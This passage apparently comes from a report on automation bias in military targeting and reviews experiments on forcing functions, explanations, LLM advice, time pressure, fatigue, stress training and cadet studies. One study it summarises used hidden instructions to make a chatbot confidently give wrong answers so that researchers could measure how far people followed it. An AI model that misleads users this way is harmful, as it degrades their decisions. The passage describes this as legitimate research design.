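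Suppose an airport screening officer catches 70% of threats and wrongly stops 3% of safe bags, for a d′ of about 2.4. Planted images make her readier to report a threat, and her catch rate rises to 85%. If her d′ stays the same, she will wrongly stop about 8.5% of safe bags, which means some 5,500 extra searches per 100,000 bags. If those bags contain one real bomb, she is 15 percentage points more likely to catch it. An airport may well accept that trade, since opening a suitcase takes a few minutes. The same shift would make a missile defence crew hesitate over far more genuine missiles.

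An airport that plants a threat image in one bag in 50 raises the apparent rate of threats to 2%, but Wolfe's volunteers still missed many more targets at that rate than at 50%. A short burst of practice worked better. Half the bags in it contained a target, and the volunteers learned after each bag whether they had been right. They remained more willing to report targets when targets became rare again.

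Wolfe and colleagues then tried this with 125 newly trained American airport screeners, in a study published in 2013. The screeners went through three sets of simulated bags with few threats, one set in which half the bags held a threat, and a final set with few. They detected more threats in the final set than in the first three, and were again more willing to report one. They all saw the sets in the same order, so some of the gain may have come from practice. Real bombs are so rare that it is hard to check whether such officers would also catch more of them.

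Planting test images also takes continuous work. Somebody has to keep adding new images, or officers will learn to recognise the old ones and score higher without getting better at spotting threats. Somebody also has to collect the results and use them. In 2016 GAO found that the US Transportation Security Administration's records of its threat image tests were incomplete.

It takes many tests to score an individual officer reliably. If an officer catches 70% of 50 planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be between about 57% and 83%. With ten tests, the range is so wide that the score is almost useless for judging her. A military staff that plants one error a week would need about a year to get 50 results, and by then many of its officers would have moved to other posts. The staff would learn more by pooling the results to see which kinds of error the whole team misses.

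Such a staff would also have to design each test carefully. A gun in a picture is obviously a threat once somebody points it out, but a wrong target recommendation needs a false record, an outdated image or a mislabelled building, along with evidence that would let a careful officer find the mistake. In November 1979, test data leaked onto NORAD's live screens and showed a false Soviet attack, so the staff would need a safeguard that stops planted recommendations from ever reaching a weapon. The tests should also include some correct recommendations that look odd, so that an officer can't get a perfect score by rejecting anything unusual.

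### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

Cognitive forcing functions are designs that make people think before they can accept an answer. The simplest requires a person to record her own decision before she sees the machine's recommendation, but lets her change it afterward.

Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs online with a simulated AI and analysed results from 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. The AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In one forcing design, people decided before seeing the AI's suggestion. In another they had to click to see it, and in the third they had to wait 30 seconds. Other participants immediately saw the suggestion with an explanation, and in some cases a note about the AI's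 confidence. Some had no AI.

| | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing design | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right ingredient, all meals** | 56% | 57% | 42% |
| **Right ingredient when the AI was wrong** | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| **Followed the AI's wrong ingredient** | 64% | 48% | – |
| **Whole decision right, all meals** | 35% | 33% | 17% |

When the AI wrongly suggested which ingredient to remove, the forcing designs cut the share of cases in which people followed it from 64% to 48%. For the whole decision, including the replacement, people followed wrong advice in 26% of cases instead of 30%, a difference that could easily be chance. People who had no AI still did much better on these meals than anyone who saw its wrong suggestion.

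Designs that forced people to think raised accuracy by 19 percentage points on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong, but they did not improve results overall. If overall accuracy rose by only one point, accuracy on the other meals must have fallen by about five points, from roughly 72% to 67%. This is a back-calculation from the table's rounded averages, and the researchers did not report that loss as a finding. It suggests that people rejected more of the AI's wrong suggestions but also more of its right ones.

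Buçinca and colleagues also found no significant difference between the three forcing designs. Their experiment therefore supports some pause or effort before accepting a recommendation, but gives no particular reason to prefer deciding first.

Other studies have found drawbacks both to seeing the AI's answer first and to answering before seeing it. Romeo and Conti report work by Cabitza and colleagues on medical diagnosis, in which doctors who saw the AI's answer first were more accurate overall but more influenced by its mistakes. Some doctors who answered first clung to their own diagnosis when the AI disagreed, even if the AI was right. Others, whose diagnosis the AI had confirmed, later trusted it too much.

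Forcing designs can also fail. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on protecting people from manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients were likely to become violent. None of the three forcing designs tested reduced the influence of biased AI recommendations, and they were least effective for people who do not enjoy demanding thought. A commander cannot assume that everyone on a shift will use a compulsory pause to think.

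Deciding before seeing the AI's recommendation is also harder for a targeting staff. Someone can name the unhealthiest ingredient in a meal by looking at it, but an officer cannot pick a target from 179 data sources before the software has sorted them. She could instead record what evidence she would need before approving any target of a given type, or describe what she sees in the latest image before seeing the software's label. Neither variant has the experimental support that the simpler versions have.

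### Showing explanations

Explanations often make an AI recommendation more persuasive without helping people judge whether it is sound. Romeo and Conti conclude from their 35 experiments that explanations make systems more acceptable to users but often fail to make decisions more accurate. Complex explanations overloaded some people. Very simple ones could be worse, because people felt informed without having learned anything they could use to catch a mistake.

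In one of the reviewed experiments, Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues gave radiologists heatmaps, which colour the parts of a mammogram that influenced the AI most. The heatmaps helped when the AI was right, but made radiologists more likely to diagnose disease that was not there when it was wrong. This was probably because the radiologists focused on the coloured areas and neglected the rest. An officer looking at Maven's yellow boxes could make the same mistake.

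*AI Watchdog* describes five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer with the explanation took less effort than working it out from scratch. If an AI identifies a building as a barracks, a paragraph of reasons does not meet that condition because the officer still has to find the evidence herself, but a link to the newest image, with its date, might meet it.

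More recent evidence from medicine is more favourable. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, published in 2026, compared several ways for a language model to explain its radiology diagnoses. Physicians were better at identifying and correcting the model's errors when it set out the reasoning that led to its diagnosis. This result fits the five earlier experiments, because a radiologist can compare each step of that reasoning with the scan. It is less encouraging for analysts who receive the model's reasoning without the raw imagery or reports behind it.

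### Advice from language models

Most of the older experiments tested aids that gave a label or a score. In a typical experiment from 2023, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, explains that the first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and that 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from 80% to 20%. Experience only partly protected against the errors, since even the most experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%.

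Language models write fluent arguments for their answers and can discuss them, so findings from the older aids may not carry over. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested three remedies on 400 people who received advice from GPT-4o. Participants answered two difficult logic questions and estimated the number of beans or sweets in two jars. They answered alone first, then saw the advice and answered again. One group's advice carried a disclaimer telling them to verify it. Another group saw highlights on the words the model was uncertain about. A third group got guidance without a direct answer and had to work out the model's conclusion themselves.

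The remedies reduced over-reliance, but mostly by making people reject more advice, good as well as bad. The plain disclaimer was the only remedy that improved people's ability to choose between their own answer and the model's, and it did so only on the logic questions. Withholding the direct answer made people rely more on themselves and take much longer. People also tended to gain more confidence after wrongly following or rejecting the advice than after choosing well, so a reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to whether she has checked properly.

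Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tried to make physicians more skeptical of the AI recommendations that warranted it. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six written cases and optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers put serious errors in three of the six recommendations. Half of the physicians saw only the advice. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light for each recommendation. Each rating was the average of scores from three language models from different families.

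Physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be small or quite large. Qazi and colleagues gave the two signals together, so the result does not show which one helped. They also reported one score for all six cases, without separating those with good advice from those with bad. The physicians may have caught more errors, used good advice more confidently, or both.

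This approach resembles the selective reviewer's in the hypothetical example of 1,000 recommendations. It depends on the warning light correctly showing where the errors are. Three models trained on similar text may share a misconception, and they will all miss an error in a database they all consult. In such a case, a green light gives the physician a new reason to stop checking. A targeting staff could base its warnings on facts that don't require another model's opinion, such as the age of the newest image or the number of separate sources. It would still have to plant errors among the recommendations with green lights to find out whether anyone was reading them.

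## Experiments on time pressure, workload and a good track record

An officer in a crisis may be short of time, busy with several jobs, tired and frightened, and may have used the same software for months without seeing it fail. These conditions have different effects. A long run of correct answers and a heavy workload both lead people to check the software's answers less. A short deadline mostly makes them worse at working out the right answer themselves. In one experiment, sleep loss made people check more.

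### How people come to drop a check

Checking a recommendation takes attention. The officer has to open another source, find the relevant fact and remember the machine's answer while she compares the two. If her workload grows, she has to pay less attention to something, and the easiest check to skip is the one on a system that has always been right. Skipping it saves time immediately and almost never causes a visible problem.

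Suppose a user can check a recommendation in 30 seconds and always catches an error. If one recommendation in 100 is wrong, she spends 50 minutes checking, on average, for each error she finds. If only one in 1,000 is wrong, she spends more than eight hours, so she could check through a whole shift and find nothing. Each check she skips then seems to have been unnecessary, and she may stop checking before a system failure shows otherwise.

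Researchers recorded this decline as it happened in an experiment with 32 engineering students. The students used the simulated spacecraft life-support system and diagnostic aid from Bahner's study. The researchers told them that the aid was reliable but not perfect, and that they should check its diagnoses before ordering a repair. Over two sessions a week apart, the aid gave 36 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one.

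Half of the students received the wrong diagnosis during the day, and seven of those 16 followed it. These seven looked at an average of 75.5% of the necessary readings in that session, and they checked less as it went on, down to 61.5% when the aid failed. The nine who caught the error averaged 94.9% and looked at every necessary reading when the aid failed. So the aid's good record did not make everyone careless, but the students who checked less had no sign for about two hours that this was a problem.

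A steady record makes an automated system's failures harder to notice, especially when people have other work. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* draws on a 1993 flight-simulation experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, in which people monitored an automated system while doing other tasks. After about 20 minutes, they were much worse at noticing its failures if its reliability had stayed constant than if it had varied. When monitoring was their only job, they noticed failures well in both cases.

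The same review found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency. This is plausible because experts know more about what can go wrong, but have usually also seen the system be right more often. Routine practice with a reliable system adds to that record of correct answers.

### Workload and checks that are hard to do

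*Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) examined 40 studies, six of them from health care, and found automation bias even in people with a single task. Researchers had long thought that it occurred only when people had several tasks at once. The single task was typically diagnosis, not monitoring, and the aid's answer was hard to verify because people had to find and combine a lot of information.

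A busy person and a person with one difficult check both have too little attention for the work, so Lyell and Coiera suggest reducing the mental load of the decision itself. Relieving a targeting officer of her other duties may not help much if she still has to search three databases to find out whether a warehouse has closed. Lyell and Coiera's evidence is uneven, though, because few of the studies tested whether people with an aid made significantly more errors than people without one.

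*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* does not fit this explanation well. It reports an experiment in which 120 participants used software that warns about dangerous prescriptions. Correct warnings greatly reduced prescribing errors. But when the software failed to warn of a real danger, omission errors rose by between 24.5% and 33.3% compared with having no software, and when it gave a false warning, participants acted on it in roughly 52% to 66% of cases. Harder tasks and interruptions made no difference to either kind of error. Perhaps participants already relied on the software so heavily in the easy tasks that added pressure could hardly increase their reliance.

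As expected, a related analysis of prescribing found that fewer people opened the relevant drug references when the software gave them wrong advice than when they had no software. People who spent less of their time on the references made more errors of both kinds.

### A 30-second deadline

Time pressure has a less obvious effect. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments in which 1,372 people could ask an AI chatbot for help with trick questions. In a well-known example of such a question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The researchers used hidden instructions to make the chatbot answer some questions correctly and confidently give the tempting wrong answer to others.

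In the first experiment, people without the chatbot answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. Those with access to it scored 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the questions, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. The 79.8% somewhat overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people reach the same wrong answers on their own. The 14-point fall in accuracy, from 45.8% without the chatbot to 31.5% when it was wrong, is a better measure of the harm.

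Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence by 11.7 percentage points, although about half of its answers were wrong. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a similar result from a study by Ong and colleagues. Clinicians felt more confident and less mentally burdened after using a conversational AI, even when they had changed a right answer to a wrong one.

In the second experiment, 228 people had 30 seconds for each question and 257 had no time limit. In the third, 238 people earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right, while 212 got neither reward nor feedback. Everyone in these two experiments also answered one question without the chatbot. "Frequent users" below are people who consulted the chatbot at least twice.

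| | No time limit | 30 seconds | No reward or feedback | Reward and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct without the chatbot** | 47% | 33% | 42% | 64% |
| **Followed its right answers** | 80% | 67% | 88% | 92% |
| **Followed its wrong answers** | 75% | 72% | 80% | 58% |
| **Frequent users correct when it was right** | 80% | 71% | 77% | 85% |
| **Frequent users correct when it was wrong** | 20% | 12% | 27% | 41% |

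The deadline made people less accurate with or without the chatbot, partly because the researchers counted unanswered questions as wrong. But it did not make people follow more of the chatbot's wrong answers. If anything, they followed less of its correct advice, though the researchers found no reliable evidence that the deadline affected correct and wrong advice differently.

When Shaw and Nave pooled all three experiments, they found a clearer cost. They looked at cases where people had consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. Without a deadline or a reward, people rejected its answer and found the right one in about 18% of these cases, and rejected it but still answered wrongly in about 6%. With the deadline, the figures were 6.2% and 13.8%. Hurried people therefore still rejected about a fifth of the wrong answers, but most of them then made a mistake of their own. (The table implies a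 higher rejection rate of 28%, perhaps because the two analyses treat unanswered questions differently.)

By this measure, time pressure roughly tripled the odds that people accepted a wrong answer instead of correcting it. The estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of 1.03 to 9.88.

It matters whether time pressure stops people from doubting or only from finding a better answer. An officer who rejects a proposed target doesn't have to find another in 30 seconds, so her doubt can still prevent a bad strike. But a missile defence crew that rejects the machine's classification has to make its own almost immediately.

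The deadline also increased the benefit of using the chatbot. Under the deadline, people working alone got 33% right, while frequent chatbot users got 71% right when the chatbot was right and 12% when it was wrong. On these figures, using the chatbot improves accuracy if it is right more than about 35% of the time, compared with about 44% without a deadline. The comparison is rough because frequent users chose to use the chatbot often and the calculation treats every mistake as equally serious. Still, an order to ignore a usually reliable system whenever time is short would probably cause more errors than it prevented.

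With reward and feedback, people followed more of the chatbot's right answers and fewer of its wrong ones, an improvement in both directions that few remedies produce. But they still followed 58% of the wrong answers, and when the chatbot was wrong they got only 45.5% of the questions right, compared with 64% without it. Shaw and Nave gave the money and the feedback together, so we can't tell which one worked. A targeting staff would find the feedback harder to copy, because the results of its work come in so slowly.

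These were low-stakes puzzles, and the chatbot had no long record of success. Medical evidence gives more reason for concern about deadlines. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* cites a report by Heudel and colleagues that automation bias is particularly strong under time pressure, in ambiguous or rare cases, and where the software encourages people to accept its answer by default. A crisis could easily combine all three conditions.

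### Fatigue

The other 16 students in the life-support experiment received the wrong diagnosis early in the morning, after more than 20 hours awake. Only one of them followed it, compared with seven of the 16 who received it during the day. As a group, the 32 students also looked at more of the necessary readings at night (97% instead of 92%) and took longer to order a repair (22.7 seconds instead of 19.6).

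The students knew they were tired and seem to have compensated by taking more care, but they also reported more effort and reacted more slowly to a secondary task. The researchers suspected that tired people might check more only when their overall workload is fairly low. An officer with a dozen urgent messages may have no secondary task that she can safely neglect.

The checks in that experiment were also simple, because students knew which readings to compare. Sleep loss can impair checks more when they require judgement. UT Austin's *sleep deprivation negatively affects split second decision making study shows* (2009) describes a test in which 49 West Point cadets had to combine information quickly in two sessions within two days. The 21 who went without sleep between the sessions got worse overall. One of the researchers, Maddox, compared this skill to deciding in a split second whether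 a possible target is an enemy soldier, a civilian or a friend.

Ferguson's *Research shows sleep loss impedes decision making in crisis* describes a Washington State University experiment which found that sleep loss may also make it harder to adapt to the unexpected. Neither study included an automated aid, but together with the life-support experiment, they suggest that a tired officer might conscientiously open the latest image and then misread it. A commander should therefore not treat the number of checks on a night shift as proof of their quality.

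### Fear

Fear is harder to study, because researchers cannot put volunteers in real danger. Driskell and Johnston's *Stress Exposure Training* (1998) summarises research on stress in general. People under stress narrow their attention, search for less information, react more slowly to things at the edge of their view and solve problems less well. They also work more rigidly, focus less on the team and help others less.

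Most of these effects would make it harder to question a recommendation. If the recommendation fills the middle of the screen and the contrary evidence is in another window, a frightened officer is likely to concentrate on the recommendation. She may also pay less attention to a colleague who objects. Rigidity could help, however, if the routine she sticks to includes a check. All of this is inference, because the research that Driskell and Johnston summarise is not about people reviewing a machine's advice.

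### Practising under stress

After the Vincennes incident, the US Navy began a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, which included stress exposure training. This training starts from a finding reported by Driskell and Johnston that, for some tasks, practice in ordinary conditions often does not improve performance when people later do them under stress. Officers who learn to question recommendations in a quiet classroom may likewise find it hard to do so under stress.

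The training has three phases:

1. Trainees learn what stresses to expect, how they will probably feel and which mistakes they are likely to make.
2. They learn skills that the job requires under stress, such as dividing their attention between tasks and deciding which task matters most.
3. They practise those skills while instructors gradually add realistic stresses. For the crew of a warship's combat information centre, these would include noise and time pressure.

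Instructors add the stress gradually because people learn a new skill best in calm conditions. Driskell and Johnston also cite evidence that stress training works only if trainees experience some success. An exercise that overwhelms a staff may teach them that they cannot cope. The first phase can also conflict with military habit. A National Research Council study concluded that people feel less stress if they know as much as possible about what is coming, but noted that armed forces often tell them as little as necessary.

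McClernon, McCauley and colleagues (2011), in *Stress Training Improves Performance During a Stressful Flight*, tested whether stress training carries over from a simulator to a real aircraft. They taught 30 people with no flying experience to hold a heading and make turns using instruments. Half also learned to keep breathing normally, ignore distractions and concentrate on their flying targets. These trainees kept one foot in cold water for five minutes before a ten-minute simulator flight and throughout it. The others spent the same time in the simulator without the cold water.

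Everyone then flew a small aircraft for 15 minutes, seeing only the instrument display. The aircraft's data showed that the stress-trained group flew more smoothly. Flight instructors who did not know which training each person had received also rated this group higher. A real flight is a different stress from cold water, so the training helped with a stress the trainees had not practised.

McClernon and colleagues also cite a review of three-phase stress training in which 67% of 37 studies found a significant improvement on a stressful task. This percentage doesn't show how large the improvements were.

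Evidence is mixed on whether the benefits of stress training carry over to new situations. Driskell, Johnston and Salas (2001), in *Does stress training generalize to novel settings?*, tested people before stress training, after it, and then with a stressor or a task that the training had not covered. The benefits persisted in both cases. But Safety+Health's *Firefighters need more effective training* describes trainee firefighters who became less stressed and reported fewer performance problems when they repeated a scenario, but whose stress returned to its level before the training when they faced a new one.

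The difference may lie in what people practised. Repeating one scenario teaches people what happens next in that scenario, while stress exposure training tries to teach skills they can use elsewhere. The researchers who studied the firefighters recommended training in varied situations, much as Hawley's team had for Patriot crews.

These experiments don't show how long the benefits last. McClernon's trainees were tested after a break of about ten minutes and a flight of about ten minutes to the practice area. Driskell and colleagues tested new conditions, not the passage of time. The experiments therefore give little idea of what an officer who takes a course in March could still do in a crisis in November.

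### Losing the skill needed to check

Using a system every day could weaken the skill people need to check it. Shaw and Nave cite a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues on doctors who used AI during colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel). Doctors who repeatedly defer to the AI's recommendations can become worse at the examination when they work without it, an effect researchers call deskilling.

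For a reviewer, the loss of skill could matter even while the system is running. An analyst can notice that software has mislabelled a building only if she can identify the building from the image herself. After a year of confirming labels, she may still open every image, and so have a perfect checking record, but no longer be able to spot a wrong label.

The life-support experiment found a short-term version of the problem. Some students had an aid that only diagnosed faults, while others had one that also made the repair once they approved it. At night, the more automated aid did more to maintain students' performance while it was available. But when the researchers switched it off for the last 40 minutes, students who had used it had much more trouble diagnosing faults at night than during the day. Those with the simpler aid had no greater trouble at night. Students were least able to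 take over when they were tired and had been relying on the more automated aid, even though they had not lost a skill over months.

The obvious precaution is for staff to work regularly without the software. Exercises are a better place for this than live operations, where staff would lose the software's benefits, which can be large. An exercise without the software also lets a commander measure whether the staff could still do the job alone. No experiment described here shows how much unaided practice an analyst would need.

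### The experiment that is missing

Some of these experiments tested people's reliance on automated advice under pressure, and others tested whether stress training helps people perform a task. None of them trained people in calm conditions to question an AI system and then measured whether they did so in a real or realistic crisis. The case for preparing staff in advance therefore combines two separate findings, that people can learn to rely less on wrong advice and that they can still use some trained skills under new kinds of stress. It is not yet known whether questioning a usually reliable machine is one of those skills.

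Armed forces could use their own exercises to test whether training that includes wrong AI recommendations helps officers reject such recommendations later. They could randomly assign officers to this training or to ordinary software training, then wait six months. In a demanding exercise with real deadlines and several competing tasks, each officer would then receive a long run of correct recommendations, some of them odd-looking, followed by a wrong one. The researchers would count how many officers in each group followed the wrong recommendation and how many correct ones each group rejected.

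About 70 officers in each group could be enough for such a test. If 44% of those with ordinary training followed the wrong recommendation, as in the daytime session of the life-support experiment, and the special training halved that share, the researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need more officers to detect a smaller effect, or to learn whether the training also made officers reject too many correct recommendations.

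## West Point cadets and the public: does military education help?

The closest evidence on whether training helps officers reject an AI's errors comes from West Point, the US Army's officer academy. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets with 702 civilians of about the same age. The cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as the civilians did, but it is much less clear that their education was the reason.

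### Identifying aircraft with an adviser

Participants compared the taper of an aircraft's wings, its wing tips and its tail with a guide to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They began with five untimed practice rounds and learned after each one whether they were right. They then had either 10 or 7 seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft. In the five easier rounds the picture showed enough to identify the aircraft, while in the five harder ones it completely obscured one of the three features.

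After most answers, an adviser made a recommendation, and the participant could keep or change her answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its recommendation was right. In about one round in nine, participants learned that their team could not reach them, and they got no advice.

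The cadets took the survey in May 2025, while enrolled in a compulsory course on international relations. Of the 529 invited, 45% completed it, in return for bonus points worth 0.1% of the course. The civilians came from an identical experiment in 2022 with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Kahn and colleagues used only those who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
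|---|---|---|
| **Practice rounds answered correctly** | 77% | 52% |
| **Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice** | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| **Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with wrong AI advice (adjusted estimate)** | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| **"Rejected" correct AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice** | 44.4% | 45.1% |

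### What the percentages count

The two pairs of figures for following wrong advice describe the same behaviour. The lower pair divides the errors by all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right. The higher pair divides them by only the rounds in which the AI was wrong, about half of the total, which roughly doubles both figures. It also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI. The higher pair better shows how often a wrong recommendation misleads someone. Its 95% confidence intervals are 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the civilians. The cadets made only 20 such errors, so the size of their advantage is uncertain.

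Even the higher pair of figures probably understates the gap, because a wrong recommendation can only mislead someone whose own answer was right, and the cadets were right more often. If both groups were as accurate in these rounds as in practice, wrong advice overturned about 11% of the cadets' correct answers and about 35% of the civilians'. These estimates are rough because the practice rounds had no time limit.

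The figures for correct advice are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues had predicted that cadets would reject less of it than civilians, and they treat the near-identical rejection rates as evidence against that prediction. But these rates seem to include people who already agreed with the AI. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of nine rounds, about 524 easier rounds should have included AI advice, and the paper counts 516. That is too many for the paper to have excluded the rounds in which the AI confirmed a cadet's answer. A cadet who answered correctly and kept her answer after the AI agreed apparently counted as rejecting correct advice.

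This could hide a real difference between the groups. If the practice scores are a fair guide, about three-quarters of the correct recommendations cadets received only confirmed answers they had already given, compared with about half for the civilians. Equal overall rates would then mean that cadets who had made a mistake were more willing than civilians to accept a correction. The same problem casts doubt on the paper's finding that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they followed wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not distinguish distrust of the AI from participants' confidence in their own answers. The study is therefore much better evidence about automation bias than about algorithm aversion.

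### Attention to how well tested the adviser was

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser that had undergone extensive testing (8.5% of the time) as for one still in testing (4.6%). They cared little whether it was an AI or a human. The civilians changed their answers about equally often in all these cases. (The paper's tables give overall rates about twice as high as those in its text, so the ratio is more reliable than the percentages.)

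Asking how well a system has been tested is a good habit, but in this experiment the well-tested adviser was no more likely to be right than the other one, because the researchers had randomised its accuracy. The result shows that cadets respond to information about testing, but not that they can tell which recommendations are wrong. The habit is useful to an army only if it gives its people honest test results, which the US Army failed to do for its Patriot crews before 2003.

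The cadets also had more mixed opinions of AI than the civilians. More of them saw beneficial uses for it, but more also thought it was dangerous. Slightly more cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, while among civilians agreement exceeded disagreement by 27 percentage points.

### Was it the education?

West Point introduces cadets in every subject to AI and to working with it. Its theme for the 2024–25 academic year was "The Human and the Machine". Cadets also learn about military decision-making and expect to use such systems in combat one day. Any of this might have made them more careful, but they were not randomly assigned to West Point or tested before they arrived, so it is impossible to be sure.

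The two groups differed in many other ways. Cadets had chosen to join the army and had been selected by West Point. They attended an American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries, and the adjusted estimate did not control for country. Cadets may also have taken more care with the task because it was military and came through their own course director.

The three years between the surveys also matter, because ChatGPT and similar tools became widely used in that time. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology, and that the average person is still a beginner with AI. The first point is fair about the task itself, but people's willingness to take an AI's advice could easily have changed once millions of them had seen chatbots make mistakes.

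The cadets' skill at the task probably explains some of the gap in switching, but not most of it. Adults in the 2022 experiment who got every practice round wrong changed their answer after AI advice slightly more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got every round right. If the relationship is linear, the cadets' 25-point lead in the practice rounds would make them about two percentage points less likely to switch. The paper's tables show a nine-point difference, with cadets switching 14% of the time and the public 23%.

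The evidence that AI lessons specifically protected the cadets is weaker still. Cadets scored nearly twice as high as civilians on a two-question quiz about AI. But once the researchers accounted for whether someone was a cadet, background in AI did not predict whether that person would follow wrong advice. If knowledge of AI were the main protection, better-informed people should have made fewer errors within each group. The analysis could have missed a modest effect, though, because the quiz was so short and the cadets made few errors.

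Defense One's headline, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), overstates what the study's design can show. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers, was more cautious. He told the outlet that the study suggests such training "could be effective", and that the cadets' training is probably not representative of the military as a whole.

The experiment also put participants under time pressure but did not reward correct answers or penalize wrong ones. It could not measure omission errors, because participants who got no advice could not revise their answers. It therefore cannot show whether cadets would notice a threat that the machine had missed.

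### When a little knowledge makes things worse

The larger experiment behind the civilian sample suggests that teaching people about AI could at first make them more easily swayed by its advice. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) scored about 9,000 adults on their knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. People with the lowest scores changed their answers after AI advice 20% of the time. The rate rose with scores to a peak of 25%, then fell to 16% among people with the highest scores.

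Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. On their account, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot have learned when to doubt it. A short course might therefore move soldiers from wariness to overconfidence. The Army's planned eight-hour Maven course could have this effect if it teaches what the software can do but not how it fails.

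The curve counts every change of answer, whether the AI was right or wrong, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. A rise from 20% to 25% could mean that people accepted more bad advice, more good advice or both. Among people who had done badly in practice, however, the share of changes that turned a wrong answer into a right one rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. This suggests that people who knew more about AI were better at judging when to follow its advice. But again, the knowledge was not randomly assigned, and people who learn to program may have been more analytical to begin with.

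General AI literacy did not fully protect the physicians who received wrong suggestions from ChatGPT. Seeing their own system fail helped the life-support trainees, but only against the kind of failure they had seen.

### What serving officers say, and what personnel do

Senior officers do not describe themselves as deferring to machines. Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 for *AI, trust, and the war room*. The officers each read nine descriptions of an AI-enabled military technology in a large war and rated their trust in it. Features such as the technology's precision, its independence from human control and the number of civilians it killed varied randomly across the descriptions.

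Civilian deaths affected trust the most. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust fell to 0.47 when the technology killed the most civilians. It was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. Officers also trusted systems that left people some control (0.68) more than fully autonomous ones (0.59), and they trusted a technology more if international rules governed it. Whether China or Russia had adopted it made no clear difference.

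These are reasonable criteria for deciding whether to buy or field a system, but officers who state them may not even apply them to that decision, and may still follow a wrong recommendation once they are using the system. Soon after the survey, Lushenko (2023) warned in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* that officers can approve technologies they do not trust. Lushenko also acknowledges that the survey did not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a crisis.

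Two experiments with military participants measured decisions instead, and their results differ. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reproduces the abstract of *Black Box Warfare*, a study of 2,015 Israeli military personnel who used a close replica of an AI targeting system. Participants showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Adding explanations reduced the aversion. One of the researchers argues, in an article for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), that people often assert automation bias in targeting without empirical evidence. The study is a useful corrective because it tested military personnel on software similar to the real system. Still, reluctance to approve a strike is an error only if the recommendation is sound, and an experiment lacks the pressure of a commander waiting for targets.

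The other experiment found that cadets were easy to sway. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 62 US military cadets to work with either a robot or a human adviser during a three-month course. At the end, the cadets faced a hypothetical choice between saving soldiers and saving civilians. Their adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians, and 30 of the 62 changed their answer. The robot and the human were about equally persuasive (49% and 48%). When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed their answer again.

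A moral dilemma has no agreed right answer, so these cadets were not showing automation bias. The experiment also had no group that reconsidered without advice, and some cadets might have changed their minds anyway. But the experiment gives reason to doubt that military education makes people generally hard to influence. Unlike the West Point cadets, who had a picture and a guide to check the AI against, these cadets had only their own values.

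### Simulated decisions to kill

People rely on a machine far more when they cannot check its answer. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested 135 students in a laboratory and 423 American adults online. Participants saw eight aerial photographs for about two-thirds of a second each, with a symbol marking either enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said from memory which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

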